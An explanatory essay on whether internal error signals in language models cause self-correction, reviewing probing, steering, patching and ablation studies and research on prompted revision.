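# Do internal signals of error cause language models to correct themselves?

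## Two explanations of why a language model corrects itself

A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on everything before it. Some of what it writes is false, and it sometimes retracts a statement, reworks a step of a calculation, or gives a different answer after a user asks it to look again. Researchers call this self-correction, and they call it intrinsic when nothing outside the model (such as a search engine, a calculator, or a better-informed user) points out the mistake. The numbers a model computes internally as it writes often carry information about whether its answer is right, and a pattern in them that carries this information is an error signal. The presence of an error signal does not show that it causes a correction, because the model could make the same correction without it.

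Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia. The model answers Sydney, ends the sentence, and then writes that this was wrong and that the capital is Canberra.

The model may have judged that "Sydney" did not fit the question while it was producing the answer, or at the full stop straight after it. The judgement did not appear in the text, but the model used it a few words later to retract the answer. This would be correction from a stored evaluation. Alternatively, the model may have made no such judgement until it checked the answer. It then compared "Sydney" with the question, much as it would compare someone else's answer, and found the mismatch. This would be correction from a fresh evaluation. The model may also have changed its answer without judging it at all. If the user wrote "Are you sure?", the request alone may have made a changed answer the likely continuation,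 and Canberra was the next most likely city. This is prompted revision, and it can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

The model's output is the same whether a correction comes from a stored evaluation, a fresh evaluation or prompted revision. The stored and fresh accounts agree that the model evaluates its answer but disagree about when. An experiment must rule out prompted revision before it can support either account. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast for how a model arrives at the confidence it states when asked, and calls the two possibilities "cached retrieval" and "just-in-time" computation.

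The same network can write "Sydney" and then judge it wrong. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) compare this to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory, where a person can fail to recall a name but still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. The network has only the question when it produces a city, but it has both the question and the finished answer when it judges that answer. They add that the probability the model gave to its own words cannot reveal such an error, because under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, that probability necessarily favours whatever the model wrote. A model that detects its own error therefore needs another signal, at least partly independent of the one that produced the answer. Either a stored or a fresh evaluation could supply it.

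### How a transformer computes its states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 has 34 layers, and each hidden state has 2,560 numbers. Gemma is an open-weight model, meaning Google has published its parameters, so outsiders can read and change the hidden states.

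Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying such networks, write one layer's work as a sum:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer l. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the state at each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens. It compares the state at the current token with the states at other tokens to set a weight for each, then adds the weighted information from them to the current state. Because layers add to the state rather than overwrite it, a much later layer can still use a pattern that an early layer wrote. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

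In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "Sydney" can therefore reflect the question and the words up to "Sydney", but nothing later, including a request to check the answer. Because earlier states never change as the text grows, the software does not have to compute them again, which avoids a lot of computation. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of serving systems, describes how each attention layer writes two vectors per token, a key and a value, into a cache. The key determines how much weight later tokens give to that token, and the value is what they receive from it.

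### Re-reading recreates the original states

This cache holds no private memory of having written the answer because, with a fixed model, it is a deterministic function of the tokens, as Zhang (2026) argues in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*. The entry for the tenth token, for example, depends only on the first ten tokens. Zhang computed the cache for a document with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, then reloaded it and let the model continue. All 24 tokens of the continuation matched those from a run that had processed the document from scratch. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, removed the cache entirely. Keys and values are fixed projections of the hidden states, so the model can always recompute them, and six models produced the same first 30 tokens with and without the cache.

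In the Sydney example, an experimenter could delete everything the model has computed, paste in the same question and answer with the same formatting, and have the model process them as given text. Every hidden state at "Sydney" and at the full stop would be the same as before, so any judgement present the first time would be present again. This is true even if the model picked "Sydney" over "Canberra" by a random draw, because the only trace of the draw is the word in the text.

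Because of rounding, a model's computations with and without the cache give slightly different results. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three open-weight models on school mathematics problems in 16-bit arithmetic, with and without the cache. Every pair of outputs differed somewhere, because the two procedures add the same numbers in a different order and so round differently. In 32-bit arithmetic the divergence shrank by eight orders of magnitude and no token changed. The 16-bit result is in tension with the exact match that Qasim and colleagues found, although outputs of up to 128 tokens give rounding more chances to change the choice between nearly tied tokens than outputs of 30. Rounding errors contain no information about whether Sydney is the capital, but they are a reason to run delicate comparisons at the higher precision.

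So the question "does the model remember its judgement or re-read its answer?" has no answer as it stands, because re-reading restores whatever there was to remember. An experimenter can instead establish the token and layer at which the judgement first arises, and the path by which it reaches the correction. If the evaluation is stored, the judgement is present at the answer or just after it, before any request for a check, and later tokens obtain it by attending to that position. Changing the hidden state at the full stop after "Sydney" should then change whether the model retracts its answer. If the evaluation is fresh, the full stop holds no judgement, and the later tokens have to attend to the question and to "Sydney". Blocking their attention to those words should then prevent the correction. Under the stored account, this should matter much less, provided the later tokens can still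 attend to the full stop.

Experimenters often use a prefill, which is text they place in the model's turn as though the model had written it. The network computes states for prefilled tokens as it does for any others, so those states can also store an evaluation of a prefilled "Sydney". So if a model retracts prefilled errors as readily as its own, that is not evidence against storage.

Two hypotheses in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) could explain why a model would evaluate its answer before being asked to. Under pre-caching, the model computes features that do not help with the current token but will help with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help with the current token happen to help with later ones too. The paper found little pre-caching in small models of the GPT-2 class and more in larger ones. A follow-up on Gemma 2, *Understanding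 the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), found that pre-cached features contributed less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than features already useful for the next token. Neither paper studies error signals. But a stored evaluation does not require pre-caching, because information about whether the answer was good might help the model predict whether a full stop, a hedge or an explanation comes next, and would then be available for a later check.

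### What breaks the identity

The recreated states equal the original ones only if everything before the answer stays the same. Adding an instruction at the top of the prompt may change every later state. Zhang makes the same point about documents processed in separate fragments. The second fragment's states are computed without the first, so joining the two caches does not give the same result as a single pass. Kumaran and colleagues rely on this equality when they show a model its earlier answer and ask for a confidence rating. They write that this yields "the exact same representation" as generation did, which is strictly true only if the same tokens precede the answer. Their rating prompt opens by announcing a question and an answer the model gave before, so if the model generated the answer without that announcement, different tokens preceded it.

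Changing the speaker label has a similar effect. Chat models use special tokens in the context to separate the user's turns from their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) places the same wrong answer, that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the model's turn or in the user's message, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) moves identical text from one role to another. If the model corrects the error under only one label, the behaviour alone is consistent with at least two explanations. The label may have changed the states at the answer itself, or it may have changed how later tokens use them.

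Some interventions leave no trace in the text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) added a direction to the model's hidden states while it processed a fixed first turn, then stopped before the second turn, which asked the model about the intervention. The text is the same as in a run without the intervention, but the cache is different. The experiment follows a design introduced in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Such cases are valuable because they are the only ones in which past states hold something that nobody could recover by processing the text again. They are also artificial, since nobody modifies the cache in ordinary use.

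### Probes, steering, patching and ablation

Four techniques do most of the work in this field. A probe is a small classifier. Researchers collect hidden states from many answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a set of weights w and a constant b so that

p(wrong) = σ(w·h + b)

comes out high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen right one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes, because a complicated one may compute the property itself and not find it in the state. They also recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels: if that one does nearly as well, the score of the first means little.

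Steering changes the state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is a direction, and α sets how hard to push along it. Often v is the average state for wrong answers minus the average state for right ones. If pushing along v makes the model retract a correct "Canberra", the direction influences retraction. But a direction found this way can include features other than error. Models tend to get obscure questions wrong, so the difference between the averages may reflect obscurity as well as error. Barez and colleagues also warn that a push can affect several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

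Patching replaces a state in one run with the state from another, and measures

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some measure of the output, such as how strongly the model favours one word over another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter first runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the states, then runs the Colosseum prompt with some of the saved states put in place of its own, and sees whether the output moves from Rome towards Paris. The choice of prompts decides what the test is about. With an Italian version of the same sentence as the source, the patch would trace where the model represents language and would say nothing about landmarks. The lesson carries over to capitals. A patch from a run in which the model wrote "Canberra" brings over the name of a city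 along with the correctness of the answer, and a change in behaviour might come from either. Taking the state from a correct answer to some other question, and comparing it with one from a wrong answer to yet another, gets around much of this.

Ablation removes information. One version subtracts from the state its component along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

One method replaces the model's whole internal state with an average over many examples, which removes whatever was specific to this answer while keeping the values in a normal range. Another subtracts the direction that carries the information, but this seldom removes the information cleanly. It can leave some behind, and it can damage other information that lies along the same direction.

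### Decodable, sufficient, necessary

These techniques support claims of different strength. A good probe shows that information can be decoded from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this with models trained so that a linguistic property, such as verb tense, could not help with their task. Probes still recovered the property reliably.

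Information is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour. Steering tests for this, as does patching a state from an intact run into a deliberately damaged one. Information is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. Ablation tests for this, as does patching in the opposite direction. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither property implies the other, and their illustration with logic gates fits self-correction fairly well. Suppose a retraction needs both an error signal and a natural place in the text to begin. These form an AND gate, so removing either one stops the retraction, and supplying only one does not produce it. Now suppose instead that a stored evaluation and a fresh one are both available, and either is enough to produce the retraction. These form an OR gate, so the stored evaluation is sufficient, but ablating it changes nothing because the fresh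 one remains.

A null result from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a signal plays no part. Real networks contain backup components that become active when others fail; in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that when steering or patching succeeds, researchers often say they have found the mechanism, although the result shows only one way to change the behaviour and there may be others. Under the paper's stricter reading, a signal is necessary in a particular case if the model would not have retracted that answer without it. Running the tests in both directions is a practical step towards showing this but does not prove it.

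### Trigger and repair

The trigger is whatever starts a correction, and the repair is the step that reaches the right answer. A trigger doesn't guarantee a repair, since a model may retract "Sydney" and then offer "Melbourne" instead of "Canberra". *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides the process further into detecting an error, locating it, and correcting it. Locating the error hardly matters for a one-word answer, but it matters a good deal for a long calculation. *The Self-Correction Illusion* cites earlier work in which models could repair a mistake when told where it was, but could not reliably find it themselves.

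Final accuracy does not separate which answers a model changes from how well it corrects them. Suppose a model names 80 of 100 capitals correctly. When asked to check, it changes a quarter of its answers regardless of whether they are right, so it changes 5 wrong answers and 20 right ones. Even if it corrects 4 of the 5 wrong answers, its score drops from 80 to 64. If it had changed only those 5 and still corrected 4, its score would have risen to 84. In their study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues therefore record separately whether the model says its answer is wrong, whether it then changes the answer, and whether the new answer is right.

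A language model can change its wrong answers more often than its right ones without judging whether they are correct. Wrong answers are more often close calls, where another answer is almost as probable, and a model that merely answers the question a second time will tend to switch on these. Greedy decoding removes the randomness from the second attempt, but the request to revise changes the context, which can be enough to tip a near-tie between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia.

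The two routes can also combine in a single correction. A weak stored signal at the full stop may raise the probability of a word like "Actually". Once that word is in the text, the model may check the answer against the question afresh over the following tokens and retract it or not depending on the result. A user's request may likewise trigger a real evaluation and not just a change of city. Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the dominant pathway for stated confidence in the settings they studied, but leave room for others. If a stored signal leads to a fresh check, ablating the signal and blocking the check would each prevent the retraction, so an experimenter who tried only one would find evidence for only one route.

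## What probes of hidden states show about correctness

If a model retracts "Sydney" because of a judgement computed at the full stop, the hidden state there must contain that judgement, and a probe should be able to find it. Since 2022, researchers have trained many probes that separate right answers from wrong ones, some with an AUROC above 0.9. Establishing what these probes detect is harder, because many features of a question or an answer correlate with correctness.

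### Asking the model, and predicting from the question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. Their first measure, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "True" when it is shown a question with the answer it gave earlier and the options "True" and "False". On trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, school mathematics and programming, answers that the largest model rated above 50 per cent were right far more often than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50 per cent. The measure shows what a model can work out when asked, but not whether it uses a stored evaluation or makes a new one.

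Their second measure, P(IK), for "I know", uses only the question. The team sampled 30 answers to each question, counted how many were right, and trained the model with an extra output to predict that share from the question's last token. After training on trivia questions from TriviaQA, the biggest model distinguished between questions it could and could not answer with an AUROC of 0.864. The same model reached 0.928 on arithmetic, which it had not trained on, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on school mathematics. The prediction also depended on context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, it rose from 18 to 78 per cent when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

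P(IK) is estimated before the model answers, so it cannot be a judgement of a particular answer. The score is the same whether the model goes on to write "Sydney" or "Canberra". The training also altered the whole network, and the original states may have held less information about correctness. To avoid this, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, left the models unchanged and fitted a linear probe to the states at the end of the question. In three model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, a probe fitted on trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for programs, with an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt would pass its tests, compared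 with 0.657 from prompt length.

### Probes for true and false statements

A probe that learns from human labels may learn what people think is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for truth without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and subtracted the average state of each kind to remove the trace of the word itself. They then fitted a probe p that minimised

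[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the useless solution of giving both 0.5. Over ten datasets the probe averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The team also put questions with wrong answers before the prompt. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe on its states stayed above 82. The false examples had little effect on most of the other models, so only one model here provides evidence that outputs can go wrong while the states stay informative.

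The formula has no term for truth, so any clear-cut feature that differs between the two statements would satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the subtraction removes the most prominent difference, "Yes" against "No", and that the method then relies on truth being the next most prominent difference, which it may not be.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labels to train a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's hidden states. They used both statements they supplied and statements the model generated. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains that Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth so that it could not succeed by learning the vocabulary of one subject. Success on supplied statements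 may not carry over to a model's own errors. Kadavath and colleagues note that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it accepts and what it rejects, and that answers from someone else may be easier to classify.

### Where the signal sits

These studies mostly used short or supplied text. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer at any length and probed every layer and token. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal was strongest at "Hartford", the part that decides whether the answer is right. The AUROCs below are for Mistral-7b-instruct, an open-weight model, on trivia, Winobias (a test of what pronouns refer to) and mathematics.

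| What the detector used | TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| State at the last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| State at the last token of the whole response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Lowest output score within the exact answer, no probe | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The rise from the first row to the second reflects information that the probe did not get from the state at the end of the question. The probe did about as well on the token just after the answer, where a stored evaluation should be available, as on the answer's last token. For Llama 3 8B, the rise on trivia was smaller, from 0.77 to 0.83.

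The probes transferred poorly between datasets. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes trained on one dataset on the others, most scored above chance, but scores computed from the model's outputs alone did nearly as well. The probes beat those output scores mainly when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. If a model uses signals like these to start corrections, it probably does not use one general signal for "wrong".

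The team also sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose among them, which raised accuracy on all three tasks. On trivia, accuracy rose little on questions the model already mostly got right, but by as much as 30 to 40 points in some other groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model may encode the correct answer and still generate an incorrect one. The result supports only a narrow reading of this claim, because the probe compared states from different responses and could pick the right answer only if the model had produced it at least once. A higher score for the state at "Canberra" than for the state at "Sydney" does not mean that the state at "Sydney" contained the name Canberra.

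### Difficulty and topic

A probe can score well just by telling hard questions from easy ones. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) uses hidden states to estimate how difficult a question is for a model before the model writes anything. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts correctness. They gave each question to a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which holds few facts and has no access to the answering model, Llama 3 8B. A classifier on the encoder's output predicted whether Llama answered correctly, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

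The highest figure came from ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which Llama's success varied widely by subject. Llama's own hidden states scored 0.89 there, only 6 points more than the encoder. When Seo and colleagues trained and tested the probes on different subjects, the encoder's score fell to 0.58 and the hidden-state score to 0.70, so much of the original score came from recognising the subject. But the gap doubled to 13 points, which suggests that the hidden states also contain something specific to Llama. Probes can also use the form of a question, since a guess between two options is right half the time. On HotpotQA, another factual set, leaving out two-option questions lowered the hidden-state score from 0.81 to 0.73.

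A probe may also detect how familiar a question is rather than whether the model's answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a test that mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training ended, which a probe can pass by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper's remedy is to add obscure questions about earlier events, which the model probably encountered in training but still gets wrong, and to compare every probe with a classifier that uses only the prompt's year, subject, length and keywords. It finds that most probing studies omit this comparison. The transfer between datasets that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found is evidence against the crudest shortcuts, but a probe that detected how obscure questions are in general would also transfer.

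Two answers to the same question share its difficulty and topic, so neither can explain a difference between them. The probe's choices among 30 samples are one such comparison. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes another, using a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. The study first tested predictions across different questions, using the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. Hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a classifier based on the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens. These figures are rough because only 45 of the 412 responses were wrong. A fine-tuned language model given the same text predicted correctness better than the word-based classifier, and the hidden states did not outperform every text-based predictor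 across questions. When the study compared two answers to the same question, the hidden states still carried some signal about correctness.

### Whether another model predicts it as well

If a signal concerns the model's own knowledge, that model's states should predict its errors better than another model's states do. Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test on two models, A and B, with 12 billion parameters each and different training data. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on trivia questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's scores therefore reflected its own knowledge to some extent, but the differences are small compared with the overall scores.

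Later comparisons often found no difference. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) paired five answering models with five predicting models and found no systematic advantage when a model predicted its own correctness. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for models predicting how their own behaviour would change if the prompt changed. A second model trained on the same data predicted these changes as well as the model itself did.

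Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explain part of this by agreement between models. Their three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones. A probe on Gemma's states can therefore predict Llama's errors by predicting Gemma's. To remove this effect, they trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, each model's own states then predicted its correctness better than another model's states did in all nine comparisons, by about 5 per cent. In mathematics they had no advantage. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which is consistent with the model retrieving facts from its own memory. Scores on these test questions were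 much lower than on the full sets, and all the states came from the end of the question, before the model had begun to answer.

A signal in a model's hidden states can cause the model to correct itself even if another model has the same signal. For example, Llama's and Gemma's states might both encode that a question is hard. But if the question is what the capital of Australia is, a signal of difficulty alone would lower a model's confidence in the correct answer, "Canberra", as much as in the wrong answer, "Sydney".

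### Concentration of the answer distribution

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. They used ten open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Each model saw the question and its options and made the prediction before answering. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the right option. The team compared it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

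consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model choosing among four cities for the capital of Australia puts 97 per cent on Sydney and 1 per cent on each of the others, including Canberra, the correct answer. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

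The team trained a linear probe on the final layer, together with small adjustable additions to the network, to predict accuracy. They tested it on questions from topics left out of training. Before training, the estimates that the models stated in words barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73, which by itself looks like self-knowledge.

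On medicine and the academic subjects, however, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model predicted success on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25 per cent, the level of chance. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

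Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic models were trained on harder multiplications and easy sums, then tested on easy multiplications, whereas subjects such as ophthalmology and philosophy were new. When the arithmetic-trained models were tested on medicine and academic subjects, their predictions followed consistency again. Yax and colleagues then measured the distance between each of 38,581 test questions and its 100 nearest training questions. Predictions resembled consistency more as this distance increased (a correlation of 0.49). The order of learning also fits their explanation, since on medicine and the academic subjects the models tracked consistency early in training and learned accuracy later, and only for the training questions.

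A model computes its output probabilities from its final layer, so a probe there might just be reading those probabilities. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. Its predictions were less accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.55. They still tracked consistency, but mostly stopped tracking accuracy on arithmetic. So the states carry information about how settled the answer is well before the output. Information about how often the model is right on a given kind of question seems to need later layers, and Yax and colleagues compare it to what an outside observer could learn from the model's record.

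The study covers recall without written reasoning, in fairly small models, and the trained additions left the models unable to answer questions. It shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may differ from what an ordinary model uses. The predictions also came before any answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues read the hidden state at the answer. Their probe sometimes ranked a rare right answer above a frequent wrong one, which a measure of concentration cannot do. However, they trained and tested the probe on the same kind of question, and this is also the condition in which predictions tracked accuracy in the present study. The probe transferred poorly to other tasks, which fits the same pattern.

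### Belief and truth

A model may represent a common falsehood it has learned in the same way it represents a fact. Chi and colleagues (2025), cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that when a model retrieves incorrect knowledge, its internal states resemble those behind a correct answer. Yax and colleagues suggest from their own results that errors a model makes very consistently may be impossible to detect from inside the model. Orgad and colleagues' results on trivia errors are consistent with this. Their probe reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 when identifying questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it kept repeating one wrong answer.

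An internal signal should therefore be most useful when the output differs from what the model otherwise represents as true, as it did when false examples misled UnifiedQA. If the model has wrongly stored "Sydney" as the answer, a check based on its stored facts won't catch the error. Researchers who study retraction have since trained probes for whether the model believes an answer, which can differ from whether the answer is correct.

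### Why a good probe leaves the cause open

Even a probe that passed all these tests would show only that the information is present. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, for example, Miao and Ungar (2026) report that a linear probe's predictions in Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts. The direction that predicted the model's stated confidence was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, with a cosine below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. Steering along the confidence direction moved the average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 66 per cent down to 29 or up to 92. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to use it when it states a confidence. In their remedy, the researchers read the accuracy probe and steer the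 stated confidence to match.

Perpendicular directions may still be connected, because later layers could convert one into the other. The angle also depended on the method and the prompt. With directions computed from differences between average states, the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it solved the problem in the same response.

A probe might predict which answers a model will later correct even if the state it reads doesn't cause the correction. When a model is nearly undecided between Sydney and Canberra, a probe at the full stop can detect the spread of its probabilities. That spread also makes the model likely to switch answers on a second attempt, even if the network never uses the state at the full stop. Probes on the steps of written reasoning have the same limitation. Only intervening on the state can show whether it causes the correction.

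## Corrections that follow from reading the text or from the request to revise

A model can correct an answer because it evaluates the text afresh or because it was asked to revise. Neither requires the model to have stored a judgement when it produced the answer. Together, they can explain much of the self-correction that researchers have observed, even in models whose hidden states contain an error signal.

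### Asking a model to review its answer

In 2023, several papers reported that language models gave better answers after criticising their first attempts. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that some of these gains depended on access to the correct answers. The experimenters had stopped a model from revising once its answer was right, so it could not go on to replace that answer with a wrong one. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues then withheld the correct answers and had each model review its answer and use the review to answer again. GPT-3.5's score on the same test fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent. GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent, and to 89.0 after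 a second review.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably judge their own reasoning. They also describe how a review prompt, by adding text to the context, may pull the model away from the answer it would otherwise give, without the model judging that answer at all. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, so a request to find problems may be enough to move the model to one of them. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 64.0 per cent on this test before any review. Three different review prompts, none of which contained any information about the question, lowered its score to 37.5, 26.0 and 24.0 per cent after one review.

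A year later, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found no major study in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. Some studies had used the correct answers, and others had started from a needlessly weak first prompt. In work on removing toxic language, for example, the first prompt often did not ask for harmless text, so the request to revise added that instruction.

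The survey's exceptions were tasks that are much easier to check than to do. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. Correction also worked when the feedback came from a reliable outside source, such as a program that runs the model's code, or when the model had further training, often on more than 100,000 examples. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that models could improve an answer when they had good feedback, but had difficulty producing that feedback themselves.

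### What newer models do when asked

Review now helps more often. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five more recent models and found that review improved the models' average score on every benchmark. The gains were largest on SAT problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but can be checked mechanically. Review removed about 66 per cent of the errors on average. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, went from wrong to right on 14.5 per cent of the problems and from right to wrong on only 0.4 per cent. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from right to wrong on 13.25 per cent of a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions.

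This pattern is consistent with a fresh evaluation, since a model can check the proposed values against the formula when it reviews them. The study did not compare review with a second, independent attempt, so part of the gain may come from solving the problem twice. But a model that fails about a fifth of the time would probably have changed more than 0.4 per cent of the answers from correct to incorrect on a second attempt.

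In the same study, one model clearly revised its answers without much judgement. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on the table and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. If it had changed only the clues it found faulty, it would have kept more of its original clues. The other models did not show this pattern, and Stav and colleagues treat it as peculiar to this model on this task.

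Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often revision helps and harms in 29 open-weight models. It lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. If a is the accuracy before revision, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

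change in accuracy = (1 − a)R − aH

On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B started at 89.3 per cent accuracy. It repaired 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4 per cent of its right ones, but lost about one point overall because it had far more right answers than wrong ones. Changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always repairs it, so R and H here measure how often the model changed its answer. It did so over six times as often when it was wrong. That may reflect a judgement, but near-ties between "yes" and "no" would produce the same difference.

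Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions with five different instructions to revise. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and a neutral wording lowered it least. More forceful instructions added more harmful changes than helpful ones. The first answers were the same each time, so the wording must have caused the extra changes. But the models may still have been judging their answers, because a forceful request might reduce how much doubt a model needs before it gives up its answer.

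A model can also detect an error without correcting it, or correct one without detecting it. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5 per cent of its errors but corrected only 26.8 per cent. A Claude model detected 10.1 per cent and corrected 29.1 per cent, so it must have corrected many errors that it had not detected. When the researchers told each model where it had itself located the error, the correction rate fell to 15.5 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 12.8 per cent for Claude.

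These are older models, but detection remains the weak point in newer work. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a model reasons one complete thought at a time, finds the first wrong thought, and resumes from the thought before it. This corrected 20 to 40 per cent more answers when an outside judge had already found the reasoning wrong. Larger models were better at locating the error but no better at deciding whether there was one.

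### A request that shifts the hidden states

A request to revise must act through the hidden states, and for some kinds of revision researchers have observed how. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, had six open-weight models complete a sentence and then revise the completion to be respectful and non-toxic. They averaged the hidden states over the words of each response and took the difference:

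shift = average state in the revised response − average state in the first response

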